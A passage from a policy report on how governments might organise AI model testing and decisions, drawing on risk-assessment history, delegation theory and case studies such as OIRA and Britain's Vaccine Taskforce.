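An agency without a democratic mandate could avoid that problem by leaving the final decision to elected politicians. Under this third arrangement, experts do the risk assessment, estimating how likely and how large a harm is, and politicians do the risk management, deciding how to respond given costs, benefits and values. For example, a testing body might report that a model can complete most of an attack on a hospital's network. A minister would then decide whether the danger justifies delaying the model's release, which would also keep it from people who defend such networks.

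The arrangement suits American law after the *Slaughter* ruling, because Congress may still be able to protect a body that only tests and reports. It also resembles the distinction Kagan drew between science and values. But it can work only if officials can tell technical questions from political ones, and if politicians can still decide well when they rely on other people's tests.

### The Red Book

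The standard account of this division came out of American disputes about chemicals. During the 1970s scientists got better at detecting substances that might cause cancer, and federal agencies had to regulate many of them on thin evidence. Their decisions on products such as saccharin and asbestos were bitterly controversial, and some critics wanted to move the scientific work from the regulators to a separate organisation. Congress ordered a study of the idea. A committee of fourteen, including one member from the car workers' union and one from a chemical company, wrote the resulting study, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book.

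The Red Book breaks risk assessment into four steps. For an industrial solvent, scientists would begin with hazard identification, which establishes whether the solvent causes cancer. Dose-response assessment estimates how the probability of cancer rises with exposure, and exposure assessment estimates how much of the solvent people breathe in. Risk characterisation combines these into a description of the danger, including how uncertain it is. Risk management comes afterwards, when officials weigh the description against engineering data and social, economic and political concerns.

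A capability evaluation of an AI model covers only part of a full risk assessment. It can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, which resembles hazard identification, and it can measure how much the model helps. It provides little information about how many people would try to misuse the model or how well their targets would defend themselves. Police and intelligence agencies know more about both than AI testers do, so a full assessment would also need their help.

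The Red Book committee rejected separate organisations for assessment, though people who want a separate testing agency sometimes treat the report as support. The committee compared four agencies, including the EPA and the FDA, and found "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another". The main problem was a lack of data, which reorganisation would not fix. Assessors and decision-makers also needed to talk to each other, and the committee expected a separate organisation to be slower to produce the reports that regulators needed. It wanted agencies to keep assessment and decision-making distinct in their thinking and their documents, with written assessments and independent scientific review of the important ones.

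This finding is weaker than it may seem, because the four agencies differed so much in their laws, staff and history that the committee called any prediction about reorganising them "unavoidably judgmental". The committee also said little about a president's staff editing results, which is the main fear about CAISI. But its point about communication also applies to AI, because testers who never hear what ministers need to decide may spend months measuring the wrong thing.

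The distinction between technical assessment and political decision lasted. In a history of its work on risk, the EPA describes the Red Book as groundbreaking and traces its principles through to the agency's current practice. A document on pesticides from before the Red Book had recommended analysing health data independently of economic effects.

### A ministry with two jobs

Britain's experience with BSE, or mad cow disease, is the best-known argument for going further than the Red Book. BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread through British herds from the 1980s. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both helping the farming industry and much of food safety. Millstone and van Zwanenberg (2005), two scholars of science policy, trace how the ministry came to serve producers. Officials in such a ministry have an obvious reason to hope that beef is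 safe.

British officials reassured the public for years before the government acknowledged, in March 1996, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Many of the policymakers responsible maintained that they had been extremely cautious and had followed the science. *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, van Zwanenberg and Millstone's study for the European Environment Agency, rejects both claims and argues that the government did not properly consider what the available evidence implied. Aldy and Viscusi's *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* (2012) calls the episode a "major policy disaster" that damaged public trust.

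The double role was probably not the only cause. An official inquiry under Lord Phillips criticised ministers and officials for not being open about the possibility that BSE could spread to humans, according to the trade publication Just Food. The inquiry also found that the government's delay in appointing expert committees held up action early in the outbreak. A separate agency could have been just as secretive or slow, but it would have had less reason to protect beef sales. The government set up the Food Standards Agency in response to the crisis.

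The same conflict can arise in AI oversight when one body both benefits from a technology and judges its safety. AISI now works in the same department as a Taskforce whose job is to spread AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has criticised the National Security Agency's double role.

The European Union separated technical assessment from political decision in its food safety law. Its general food law of January 2002, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), created the European Food Safety Authority. The Authority assesses a risk and publishes its opinion, and the European Commission decides what to do. The law's definitions (EUR-Lex, 2021) closely follow the Red Book. They divide risk assessment into four similar steps and describe risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment".

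The law requires the Commission to consider the scientists' assessment, but not to follow it. Under its article on *Risk analysis*, decision-makers must also take into account other legitimate factors and, in some circumstances, the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act before the evidence is complete. The preamble lists some of those other factors, including ethics, tradition, economic effects and whether a control is feasible. The Commission may therefore restrict a food even if it accepts that the food is fairly safe.

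The chapter on the *European Food Safety Authority* (2008) bases the Authority's standing on its independence, the quality of its science and the openness of its methods, but also says it is legally required to work with the Commission and national governments to keep assessment, management and communication coherent. This requirement partly addresses the concern about communication raised in the Red Book. The EU has not copied the arrangement for AI, since the AI Office that evaluates models is part of the same Commission that can fine their developers.

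### Values inside the measurements

Critics object that nobody can cleanly separate assessment from decision, because scientists make value judgements throughout their work. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous chemistry task on each attempt. Testers who give it one attempt will almost certainly report a failure. If they give it a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent. The right number of attempts depends partly on facts about how persistent criminals are, but also on how much the testers want to guard against a rare and determined one.

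Safety margins raise the same difficulty. Because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, testers may want to flag a model somewhat before it reaches the level that worries them. A wider margin delays more harmless models but lets fewer dangerous ones through, so deciding how wide to make it is a value judgement. Setting a capability threshold involves the same choice, so a politician who leaves the threshold to experts has handed over part of the decision, perhaps without noticing.

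Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, has argued for decades that experts and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins. The National Research Council moved toward this view in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*, which recommended that the people affected by a decision help frame the questions before scientists start their analysis.

The Red Book had already conceded much of this. It noted that scientists must often guess, as when they estimate the effects of low doses on people from the effects of high doses on animals. Several mathematical methods may fit the data, and choosing among them can involve policy as well as science. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and distinguished them from the wider social and economic choices of risk management.

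It proposed handling them with guidelines that tell assessors in advance which method to use when the evidence doesn't settle the question. For AI, a guideline could set the number of attempts a model gets, the tools it may use and the size of the safety margin. Ministers could approve the guideline in public before anyone knew which company it would hurt, and testers would then apply it to every model. Testers could also report results under several assumptions, so that a minister who cares most about persistent attackers can use the score for a hundred attempts.

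Guidelines like these are worth trying, although the American precedent is discouraging. Federal agencies agreed on common guidelines for cancer-causing chemicals in 1979, but these did not last long. The National Research Council still recommended new ones, with exceptions for unusual evidence and a standing board to keep the methods current. Guidelines cannot foresee every choice, so testers will still have to make some value judgements. But other questions are purely factual, such as how many attack steps a model completed.

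### How much advice gets through

Even with a clear division of roles, a politician has to learn what the experts know. Economists have studied this problem with simple mathematical examples. Suppose an AI model's true danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The testers know this number, but the centre of government, which decides how strictly to restrict the model, does not. The centre wants the restriction, measured on the same scale, to equal the danger. Its loss is the square of its error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The testers are more cautious and want the restriction to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, b, which both sides know.

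If the centre lets the testers decide, they always choose a restriction that is too strict by b, and the centre loses b², or 0.010 when b is 0.1.

If the centre keeps the decision and asks for advice it cannot check, testers who want tighter restrictions than the centre does have a reason to exaggerate. For example, if the danger is 0.5 and the testers want a restriction of 0.6, they would report a danger of 0.6 to a centre that believed them and set the restriction to match. A centre that understood this would subtract 0.1 from their report. The testers would then report 0.7, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an expert in this situation in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

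With b at 0.1, the testers can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The centre then sets the restriction at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of 0.3, the testers want a restriction of 0.4, which is equally far from both. They prefer the lower restriction when the danger is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so they have no reason to lie. But "high" covers 70 per cent of cases, so a model with a danger of 0.35 gets the same restriction as one with 0.95. The centre's average loss is 0.031, about three times its loss from delegating.

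More ranges would give the centre more information, but honest reporting requires each range to be wider than the one below it by 4b. With three ranges and b at 0.1, the second would be 0.4 wider than the first and the third 0.8 wider, which already adds up to more than the whole scale. In general, N ranges fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With the largest N that fits, the centre's average loss is

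1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss the centre would have if all the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss caused by their unequal widths.

| Disagreement (b) | Ranges (N) | Loss if the testers decide | Loss if the centre decides on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.0065 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

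Once b reaches 0.25, only one range fits, so the advice contains no information and the centre chooses 0.5 every time. Delegating is still better until b reaches about 0.289, where b² equals 1/12. Beyond that, the centre does better by choosing 0.5 itself, because the people it would delegate to want something too different.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, draws the general conclusion that a leader should delegate to a better-informed expert unless their disagreement is large compared with the leader's uncertainty. This poses a problem for the view that experts should advise and politicians should decide. In the example, whenever the testers' unverifiable advice conveys any information, the centre would do better to let them choose. A government that knows little about a new AI model also has more reason to delegate than one that understands it well.

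The result depends on the kind of decision the centre faces. *Accept or reject*, a study of approval decisions, finds that when the decision-maker must say yes or no and has no information of its own, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome. Decisions about releasing a model sometimes take this form, though a government can often choose among delays, safeguards and limits on who gets access.

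Go-betweens can also change the result. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who receives a junior official's information through a senior official. If the two officials have opposite biases, the way the senior filters the information can make the junior more willing to reveal it, and for some levels of disagreement advice then works better than delegation. In theory, cautious testers who report through an official keen on growth might therefore inform a minister better than testers who report directly. That depends on all of them understanding each other's biases, which would be difficult in a real ministry.

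A centre can also get better advice by limiting in advance which decisions it may take. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study a leader who does this before hearing from an expert. In the example with b at 0.3, suppose the centre commits to choosing between two levels of restriction, 0.34 and 0.66. The testers will then honestly report a danger below 0.2 as low, because they know the centre cannot respond by removing nearly all restrictions. The centre's average loss falls to 0.058, lower than if it guessed or delegated. A government could do something similar by publishing a short list of responses to test results and sticking to it, although the commitment is weak if a leader can easily change the list.

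### Results that others can check

These losses all arise because the centre cannot check what the testers tell it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an older line of work, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, on experts who can withhold information but cannot lie, a restriction that greatly changes the results.

Suppose the testers can hide a result but cannot forge one. If they find a danger of 1, they will show it, because it gets them the strictest restriction. The centre can then infer that any hidden result is below 1. Testers who find 0.9 will show theirs too, since hiding it would make the centre assume something lower. The same reasoning applies all the way down the scale, so the testers gain nothing by hiding a result. The centre learns the true danger and its loss falls to zero, which is better than it can do by delegating, however small its disagreement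 with the testers.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for making testers publish. The argument holds only if the centre knows that a result exists, since testers who stay silent might not have run the test. A public list of planned tests would help, and a legal duty to publish results by a deadline would help more. The results must also be hard to fake. A single score with no account of the tasks, tools and number of attempts is close to unverifiable advice. For tests that contain military secrets, a second team with security clearance could repeat some of the work.

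In the example, the centre needs only to see the evidence itself, so a confidential report would be enough. Publication guards against a different danger, that the centre may learn the truth and ignore it. If Britain's agriculture ministry had published its evidence on BSE earlier, outside scientists could have challenged its reassurances, whatever ministers privately believed.

### Why testers without authority may look less hard

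In practice, testers have to find the truth through tedious and expensive work, though the discussion so far has assumed they know it from the start. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model how the right to decide affects an expert's willingness to do this work. A superior and a subordinate each choose how much effort to put into learning about possible projects. The superior picks her own favourite project if she learns enough, and accepts the subordinate's proposal if she learns nothing.

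Suppose that, whoever has the final say, there is a 40 per cent chance that the centre learns enough to choose for itself, and that its choice is worth half as much to the testers as their own. If the centre has the final say, the testers' findings affect the outcome only in the other 60 per cent of cases, so finding something out gains them 60 per cent of the full value on average. If the testers have the final say, they get the full value when they find something out. When they don't, they get 20 per cent on average, because an informed centre's choice gives them half the value in 40 per cent of cases. Finding something out therefore gains them 80 per cent of the full value, a third more than when the centre decides.

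A leader who delegates authority to an expert gets more effort from the expert but loses control over the choice, and Aghion and Tirole do not think either effect always outweighs the other. Formal authority can also differ from what they call real authority. A busy leader may approve nearly everything that subordinates propose, so the subordinates in effect decide. This is likely in AI oversight, where the head of government has little time and companies want quick answers. Testers may then have more influence than the law gives them, but voters will hold the minister responsible, even if the minister barely read the report.

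Subordinates whose aims differ enough from the leader's may also hide early findings that would help the leader investigate and overrule them. In the model, an independent expert has no reason to do this, because the expert always benefits from a better-informed leader. When aims are close, however, being a subordinate can encourage people to share what they know. A testing body close to a sympathetic prime minister might therefore be quite open with him but become guarded under his successor.

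Real testers have motives the model omits, such as scientific reputation and worry about the harm itself. AISI cannot stop a release, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have credited it with finding vulnerabilities in their models. This suggests testers will work hard without formal authority if developers act on what they find. Publication gives them another incentive, because a published finding can influence developers and voters even if a minister ignores it.

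Governments can also share authority between political leaders and technical experts. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the expert acts without prior approval and the leader can reverse the decision, but only with great difficulty. The leader then intervenes only when a great deal is at stake, so the expert keeps most of the incentive to investigate. In AI oversight, the difficulty could be political. For example, a minister who departs from the technical body's recommendation might have to publish and sign the reasons. Dessein, by contrast, finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the leader worse off unless the disagreement is extreme. But unlike a company's managers, elected leaders answer to voters for the result, which gives them a reason to keep a veto.

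Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, argues that the effect of sharing control with an expert depends on which decisions the leader shares. Giving an expert control over one activity improves the expert's advice about another if the two are complementary, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile, but worsens it if one can replace the other. Requiring safeguards on a model and checking whether they work are probably complementary, so letting testers control the checks could improve their advice on the safeguards. Delaying a release and monitoring the model afterwards are closer to substitutes, so splitting control over them might give testers a reason to slant their advice.

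### What the calculations leave out

The numbers above come from a much simpler setting than AI oversight, where a model's danger is not a single number and testers do not know it exactly. Testers may miss a skill because they chose poor tasks, and publishing their results will not reveal a skill that nobody found. Squared losses also treat too much and too little caution as equally bad, but missing a weapons capability is far worse than a needless month's delay. Accounting for that difference could change how delegation compares with advice.

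The examples also include only one group of experts, who give advice once. A real government can compare AISI's findings with those of CAISI or a university, and testers who exaggerate this year will find it harder to persuade anyone next year. Comparison and reputation both make unverifiable advice more useful than the table suggests. The examples also leave out developers, who control access to the models and can lobby the centre directly with their own test results.

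The centre in the example knows exactly how far its testers' aims differ from its own. In practice, an election can suddenly change that difference, and a new leader may mistake honest warnings for bias. The calculations also measure every loss by the centre's own preferences. If a leader cares more about pleasing an AI company than about protecting hospitals, a decision that shows no loss in the calculations could still be bad for the public.

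## How coordinating offices have performed in technical regulation

Governments have used central offices in technical fields for decades, and their record in genetically modified crops, federal rule-making, financial stability, cybersecurity and vaccines can be compared with the theory. The offices did very different jobs, and nobody knows what would have happened without them, so the cases are better evidence of how central offices fail than of how much they help.

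### Dividing biotechnology among three agencies

By the early 1980s, scientists could move genes between species, and companies wanted to test altered plants and bacteria outdoors. No federal law addressed the technique by name. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) proposed a framework at the end of 1984 and published the final version, the *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*, on 26 June 1986.

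OSTP's main decision was to regulate products under existing laws, regardless of the technique used to make them. The Department of Agriculture took crops, because it already had powers over plant pests. The FDA took food and drugs, and the EPA took pesticides and industrial microbes. Some products needed review by all three. For maize that made its own insecticide, the EPA reviewed the insecticide, the Department of Agriculture the plant and the FDA the food. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, also wrote a policy and concluded that it needed no new rules (*Biotechnology*, 1986).

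Companies therefore learned within about eighteen months which agency to ask, without waiting for Congress. OSTP achieved this with very little formal power. It cited no legal authority for its 1984 proposal, as Fogleman (1987) notes in *Regulating Science*. OSTP had first wanted a science board that could supervise and review the agencies' work, but it got a committee that could only advise (Hoffmann 1989).

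The old laws also left gaps. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture decided that it could not regulate a new herbicide-tolerant lawn grass because the company had made it without using any material from a plant pest, although this did not affect how easily the grass could spread. The EPA had approved StarLink, a type of maize, only for animal feed because its insecticide might cause allergies. In 2000 it was found in taco shells, and food companies had to recall hundreds of products. The EPA's restriction depended on farmers and grain dealers keeping StarLink separate from maize meant for food, and no agency had made sure that they did.

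OSTP revised the Framework in 1992, telling agencies to base their oversight on a product's risks. The next revision did not begin until 2015, when the White House's *Improving Transparency and Ensuring Continued Safety in Biotechnology* acknowledged that the public could find the three agencies' rules hard to understand. In 2016, the White House's *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* described the system as challenging, "especially for small companies". The first task it gave the agencies was to clarify their roles, which OSTP had set out to do in 1986.

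The White House finished that update in January 2017. The Department of Agriculture then rewrote its own rules in 2020, and a federal court threw them out in December 2024. Another proposal on biotechnology products reached the White House on 8 June 2026 and was still under review on 19 July, according to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). The Framework has lasted forty years, so OSTP's division of responsibilities was at least workable, but the office was slow to fix its problems.

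### Reviewing other agencies' rules

The office reviewing that proposal is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. Congress created it in 1980, President Reagan gave it the job of reviewing agencies' rules in 1981, and an order that President Clinton signed in 1993 still sets the basic procedure.

An agency first tells OIRA which rules it is planning and which it considers significant, and OIRA can disagree with that classification. A rule is significant if, for example, it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or conflict with another agency's work. The agency then submits each significant draft, and for the most expensive rules it includes an estimate of costs and benefits. OIRA's analysts study the draft and send it to other departments and White House offices for comment. Companies or campaigners can also ask for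 a meeting. The analysts pass questions and requested changes back to the agency, often several times.

OIRA usually clears the draft, though an agency may withdraw it first. Occasionally OIRA returns a draft and explains why. Clinton's order allows 90 days for review, with extensions. When the agency publishes the rule, it must disclose the changes that OIRA requested.

OIRA completed 450 reviews in 2025 and had 111 more under way on 5 January 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, Crews (2026) calculates from official data that a review typically takes about two and a half months. Reviews were shorter from 1991 to 1993, even though OIRA handled many more rules. The comparison is a little unfair because Clinton's order removed most minor rules from review and left OIRA with the difficult ones.

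Staffing is another likely cause of delay. OIRA had about 90 staff in the early 1980s and roughly half that number thirty years later. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours regulatory review, President Obama's jobs council noted the decline in 2011 and recommended more staff. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) tested the connection on more than 22,000 rules. It found that reviews took longer when OIRA was short of staff and overworked, and that presidents then found it harder to speed up their priority rules. Politics also affected the length of reviews. The study compares busy and quiet periods, so something else could explain part of the difference, but the sample is large and the staffing explanation is plausible. The finding also weakens the claim that central control is fast,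 since a president who orders a quick review still needs analysts to carry it out.

The Trump administration has since given OIRA more to do. A memo from its acting head limited reviews of deregulatory actions to 28 days and reviews of some repeals to 14, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda*. The February 2025 order on independent agencies also brought OIRA new subjects. In May 2025 it finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, and it now reviews nuclear safety rules too (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). Bolton and colleagues' results suggest that other reviews will take longer unless OIRA gets more analysts. Analysts could also meet the deadlines by reviewing rules less carefully.

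Scholars disagree about how much difference this review makes. Acs and Cameron, two political scientists, found no evidence that agencies try to avoid OIRA. Agencies did produce fewer rules of lesser economic importance under President George W. Bush, but Acs and Cameron attribute this to the people he appointed to run them. But Bednar's (2025) survey of federal executives found that presidents and those acting for them have a great deal of influence. Both findings could be right if much of that influence comes through appointments.

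Defenders of OIRA argue that it is harder to capture than a specialist agency. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness paper *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* reasons that a chemical company gains a lot by befriending the officials who regulate chemicals, but less by befriending an office that also reviews rules on fishing, trucks and school meals. Other agencies' comments also make it harder for one lobby to control the result. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, replies that White House staff worry more about political consequences than agency staff do, and that the review can become "a fig leaf" for political decisions. The president's donors may find an office with a broad remit easy to influence, even if a single company does not.

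### Whether OIRA changes scientific findings

The criticism of OIRA most relevant to AI testing is that it changes agencies' science as well as their policies. The best evidence for this concerns the EPA's assessments of toxic chemicals, which estimate how dangerous a substance is but do not set rules. In the 2000s the White House budget office added rounds of comment by other departments, including some that had polluted land with the same chemicals and might have to pay to clean it up. The public could not see the comments. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, warned that this process damaged the assessments' credibility. In 2009 the EPA took back control of the assessments and began publishing the comments.

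Another common example is coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations. In October 2009 the EPA sent OIRA a draft rule that would have treated it as hazardous waste. The EPA's 2010 proposal included a weaker alternative, which the agency eventually chose. Steinzor (2012) uses the case to argue that presidents should stop reviewing individual rules and rely on the people they appoint to lead the agencies. But whether to treat ash as hazardous is partly a question of cost, so weakening the rule differs from lowering an estimate of how much arsenic gets into drinking water. The White House also held up FDA guidance on COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, and that guidance again concerned what the agency would require of companies.

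Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defended it by writing that most of its work is passing on the concerns of other agencies, many of them technical. He had an obvious interest in doing so, but other departments do employ scientists who can spot real mistakes. The disclosure rule also lets outsiders compare many drafts before and after review, which should make tampering risky.

There is strong evidence that OIRA delays rules and changes policies, but much weaker evidence that it regularly rewrites scientific findings, though secrecy made this hard to check in the case where suspicion was greatest. An AI testing body whose reports go through a similar review could lose credibility even if nobody changes the text, as the EPA's chemical assessments did. Publishing the testers' original draft along with every requested change would largely solve this problem, except where the results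 are secret.

### Coordination by a committee of regulators

In 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for dangers that no single regulator would notice. The council has ten voting members, most of them heads of financial regulators, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. Its strongest power is to place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the whole financial system. Doing so requires a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's.

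By the end of 2014 the council had used this power on four large companies, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned the decision, partly because the council had departed from its own guidance and ignored the costs to the company. The council released the other three between 2016 and 2018. One of them, GE Capital, had sold off much of its business, so the pressure probably did some good. But a new administration with less interest in the power had also taken office, and by 2018, eight years after the law passed, the council was no longer using it on any company.

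The Financial Stability Oversight Council did better at ending a deadlock. In August 2012 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a plan to make money market funds safer because she could not get a majority of her fellow commissioners to support it. These funds hold short-term loans, and many investors treat them like bank accounts. In November the council published its own proposals, which pushed the commission to act, though the commission still decided what to do. The reforms it adopted in 2014 were not enough, since investors rushed to withdraw money in March 2020 and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

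### A cyber policy office beside an operating agency

American cybersecurity had too many agencies and nobody in charge. The White House abolished its cybersecurity coordinator's post in 2018. Two years later, the Government Accountability Office's *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (2020) counted 23 federal bodies with cybersecurity roles. PubKGroup reported that GAO urged Congress to restore the post or create another with authority over policy and budgets. Congress created the National Cyber Director in a law that took effect in January 2021. The director can advise on agencies' budgets, but GAO had wanted the post to have more power than that.

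The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does most of the operational work. It gives other agencies tools to monitor their networks and warns companies about attacks. Before the director's order to CAISI in June 2026, the White House office worked mostly through plans, budget advice and meetings.

The office's main early product was a national strategy in March 2023, followed by a plan in July that assigned the work. More than two years later, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) found that the office still had no good way of measuring results. It could count the guides that agencies had published, for example, but that count would not show whether hospitals were suffering fewer break-ins. Officials partly agreed and promised better measures in 2026.

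GAO also wanted cost estimates for the initiatives that warranted them. The office refused because another central office, the White House budget office, restricts what agencies may disclose about future spending. Third, GAO asked the director to lead a strategy for protecting data against quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Officials were open to the idea but said the answer depended on their new director. Critics of central offices expect this kind of delay when leaders change.

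The office did no better with basic records. According to FedScoop's coverage of a GAO report on the federal cybersecurity workforce, agencies counted about 64,000 employees costing $9.3 billion and 4,151 contractors costing $5.2 billion as of April 2024. That is roughly $145,000 per employee and $1.25 million per contractor, so agencies almost certainly missed most of the contractors. GAO called the figures unreliable and put much of the blame on the director's office.

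CISA has also had many problems. In 2021 GAO found that the agency had not finished reorganising, had no overall deadline for doing so, and had not settled who would manage what during an attack. In 2025 GAO reported that CISA's monitoring programme had generally met expectations for one new approach to network security, but that the agency still had important work to complete on individual devices and cloud services. Politicians can also shrink an operating agency. Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) published a letter in August asking GAO to look into the loss of nearly a third of CISA's workforce, which having a coordinator in the White House evidently did not prevent.

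CISA's work is easier to evaluate than that of the director's office because CISA supplies tools, and auditors can check whether they work and whether agencies have them. The director's office supplies plans, and without measures of results, nobody can tell whether they help.

### Buying vaccines in 2020

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce is the best example of a small central unit that worked. The government set it up in April 2020 to find and buy COVID-19 vaccines. It started badly, with a first team that came from the business department and had few contacts in the drug industry. One scientist who attended an early meeting told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the taskforce risked becoming "a talking shop".

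In May 2020 the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, asked Kate Bingham, an investor in biotechnology companies, to lead the Vaccine Taskforce. Bingham (2025), in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, says her conditions were a clear mandate, a direct line to the Prime Minister, a dedicated budget, control over communications and a six-month term. She also asked to stay in the business department. When she arrived, she learned that officials had hired management consultants with no vaccine expertise to survey the field. She gave the job to industry specialists instead.

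The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes how the UK's Vaccine Taskforce cut a list of about 190 possible vaccines to 23, chose 12 for detailed checks and then negotiated with the most promising companies. The Taskforce estimated in its business case that any one vaccine had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of success, so it bought seven, of several types. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would work was about 30 per cent at 5 per cent each, and about 52 per cent at 10 per cent each. The true odds were somewhat worse because most of the vaccines targeted the same part of the virus and could have failed together.

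The government had to pay before it knew which vaccines worked. By 8 December 2020 it had agreed to £914 million in advance payments, some of which it could not recover. The business department normally took four weeks to approve large investments, but cut this to seven to nine days for the Taskforce. A panel of four ministers then made the final decision. Bingham's experts made recommendations and the ministers committed the money, which is much like the division of roles in the Red Book.

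The Vaccine Taskforce's results were very good. Britain agreed a deal with Pfizer on 20 July, two days before the United States and almost four months before the EU, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). Britain gave the first dose on 8 December, and all seven vaccines eventually won approval. The Taskforce was slower to buy Moderna's vaccine. Canada and the United States had bought it by August, but Britain did not do so until November.

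Hallett, the judge who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, published her findings on vaccines in April 2026. Her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites a study which estimated that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. The Taskforce can be credited with only some of those lives, because Britain would still have got vaccines without it, but later. It brought them forward by weeks or months, when hundreds of people were dying each day.

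The Taskforce also made mistakes. Public Health England complained that some senior groups lacked people with experience of giving vaccines, and the agency did not get regular senior representation on the main board until September. The Taskforce spent £127 million on a plant in Essex that never had to make COVID-19 vaccines, though the plant was insurance against a shortage and the spending looks wasteful mainly in hindsight. The Taskforce's reports on different vaccines had no common scoring system, which made its choices harder for auditors to check.

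### Which conditions made the Taskforce work

Bingham's direct line to the Prime Minister may have mattered less than people assume. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she had asked for it because it would give her authority, but according to her statement she did not deal with Johnson very often. She spoke to the business secretary most weeks. The line probably helped because other officials knew about it. The government's review gives more credit to attention from the top of government, including weekly briefings for the Prime Minister during the pandemic.

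The Vaccine Taskforce clearly did not need to be at the centre of government to succeed, because it was in the business department. Bingham found the Cabinet Office a nuisance. It asked for spreadsheets twice a week and invited her senior staff to meetings about giving out vaccines, which was not their job. She also thought the Treasury took too long to approve the budget. The AI Taskforce, by contrast, is inside the Cabinet Office.

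Expertise and money seem to have mattered more. In December 2020, people from outside the civil service held about 80 of the Taskforce's 202 full-time posts, and some of them had run vaccine trials or factories. They could judge a company's claims, and ministers had accepted in advance that some of the money might go to failures. The unit also had a simple aim that nearly everyone in government shared. One party to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry argued in its closing submission that the parallel effort to find treatments was slower, more bureaucratic and less successful. That party was arguing on behalf of people whom vaccines could not protect, and Hallett counts one treatment, dexamethasone, among the successes. Still, the comparison suggests that a taskforce achieves less when the government gives it lower priority.

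The medicines regulator, not the Vaccine Taskforce, judged whether the vaccines were safe enough to use, and it dealt directly with the companies. The Taskforce could therefore push for speed while people who gained nothing from a purchase checked the vaccines. The AI Taskforce has no equivalent regulator, because AISI cannot block a release.

Hallett credits the Taskforce but also decades of research, Britain's existing network for clinical trials and the regulator's new ways of working. None of these would have been ready in 2020 if the government had started building them that spring.

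### One-off decisions and continuing work

Central offices did best when a decision was enough to solve the problem. OSTP assigned products to agencies, the financial council pushed a divided commission to act, and the Vaccine Taskforce signed contracts. In each case the delay came mainly from unclear responsibility or disagreement, and people close to a leader can often resolve both.

Coordinating offices did worse at ongoing work, such as updating the biotechnology rules, measuring the effects of a cyber strategy or keeping track of the federal workforce. This work brings a leader little attention, and the officials who start it often leave. The Vaccine Taskforce's members seem to have recognised the problem, because they recommended that a permanent agency succeed them (Vaccine Taskforce, 2025). The government instead split the Taskforce's functions between two existing bodies in 2022.

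OIRA is the main exception, having reviewed rules under presidents of both parties for more than forty years. *Beyond Structure and Process*, a history based on archival documents, attributes OIRA's effectiveness more to the staff, bargaining power and reputation it built up over time than to Reagan's executive order. So a central office can do continuing technical work if it keeps experienced people, but OIRA checks analysis that agencies have already done and has never had to run experiments itself.

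## How specialist agencies have performed in technical regulation

Unlike OIRA, specialist agencies do technical work themselves. The American regulators of drugs, nuclear power and aircraft are the most useful comparisons for AI because each had to judge a complicated product that its maker understood better than the government did.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied for US approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was weak and sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She did this several times, while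 the company kept calling and complained to her superiors.

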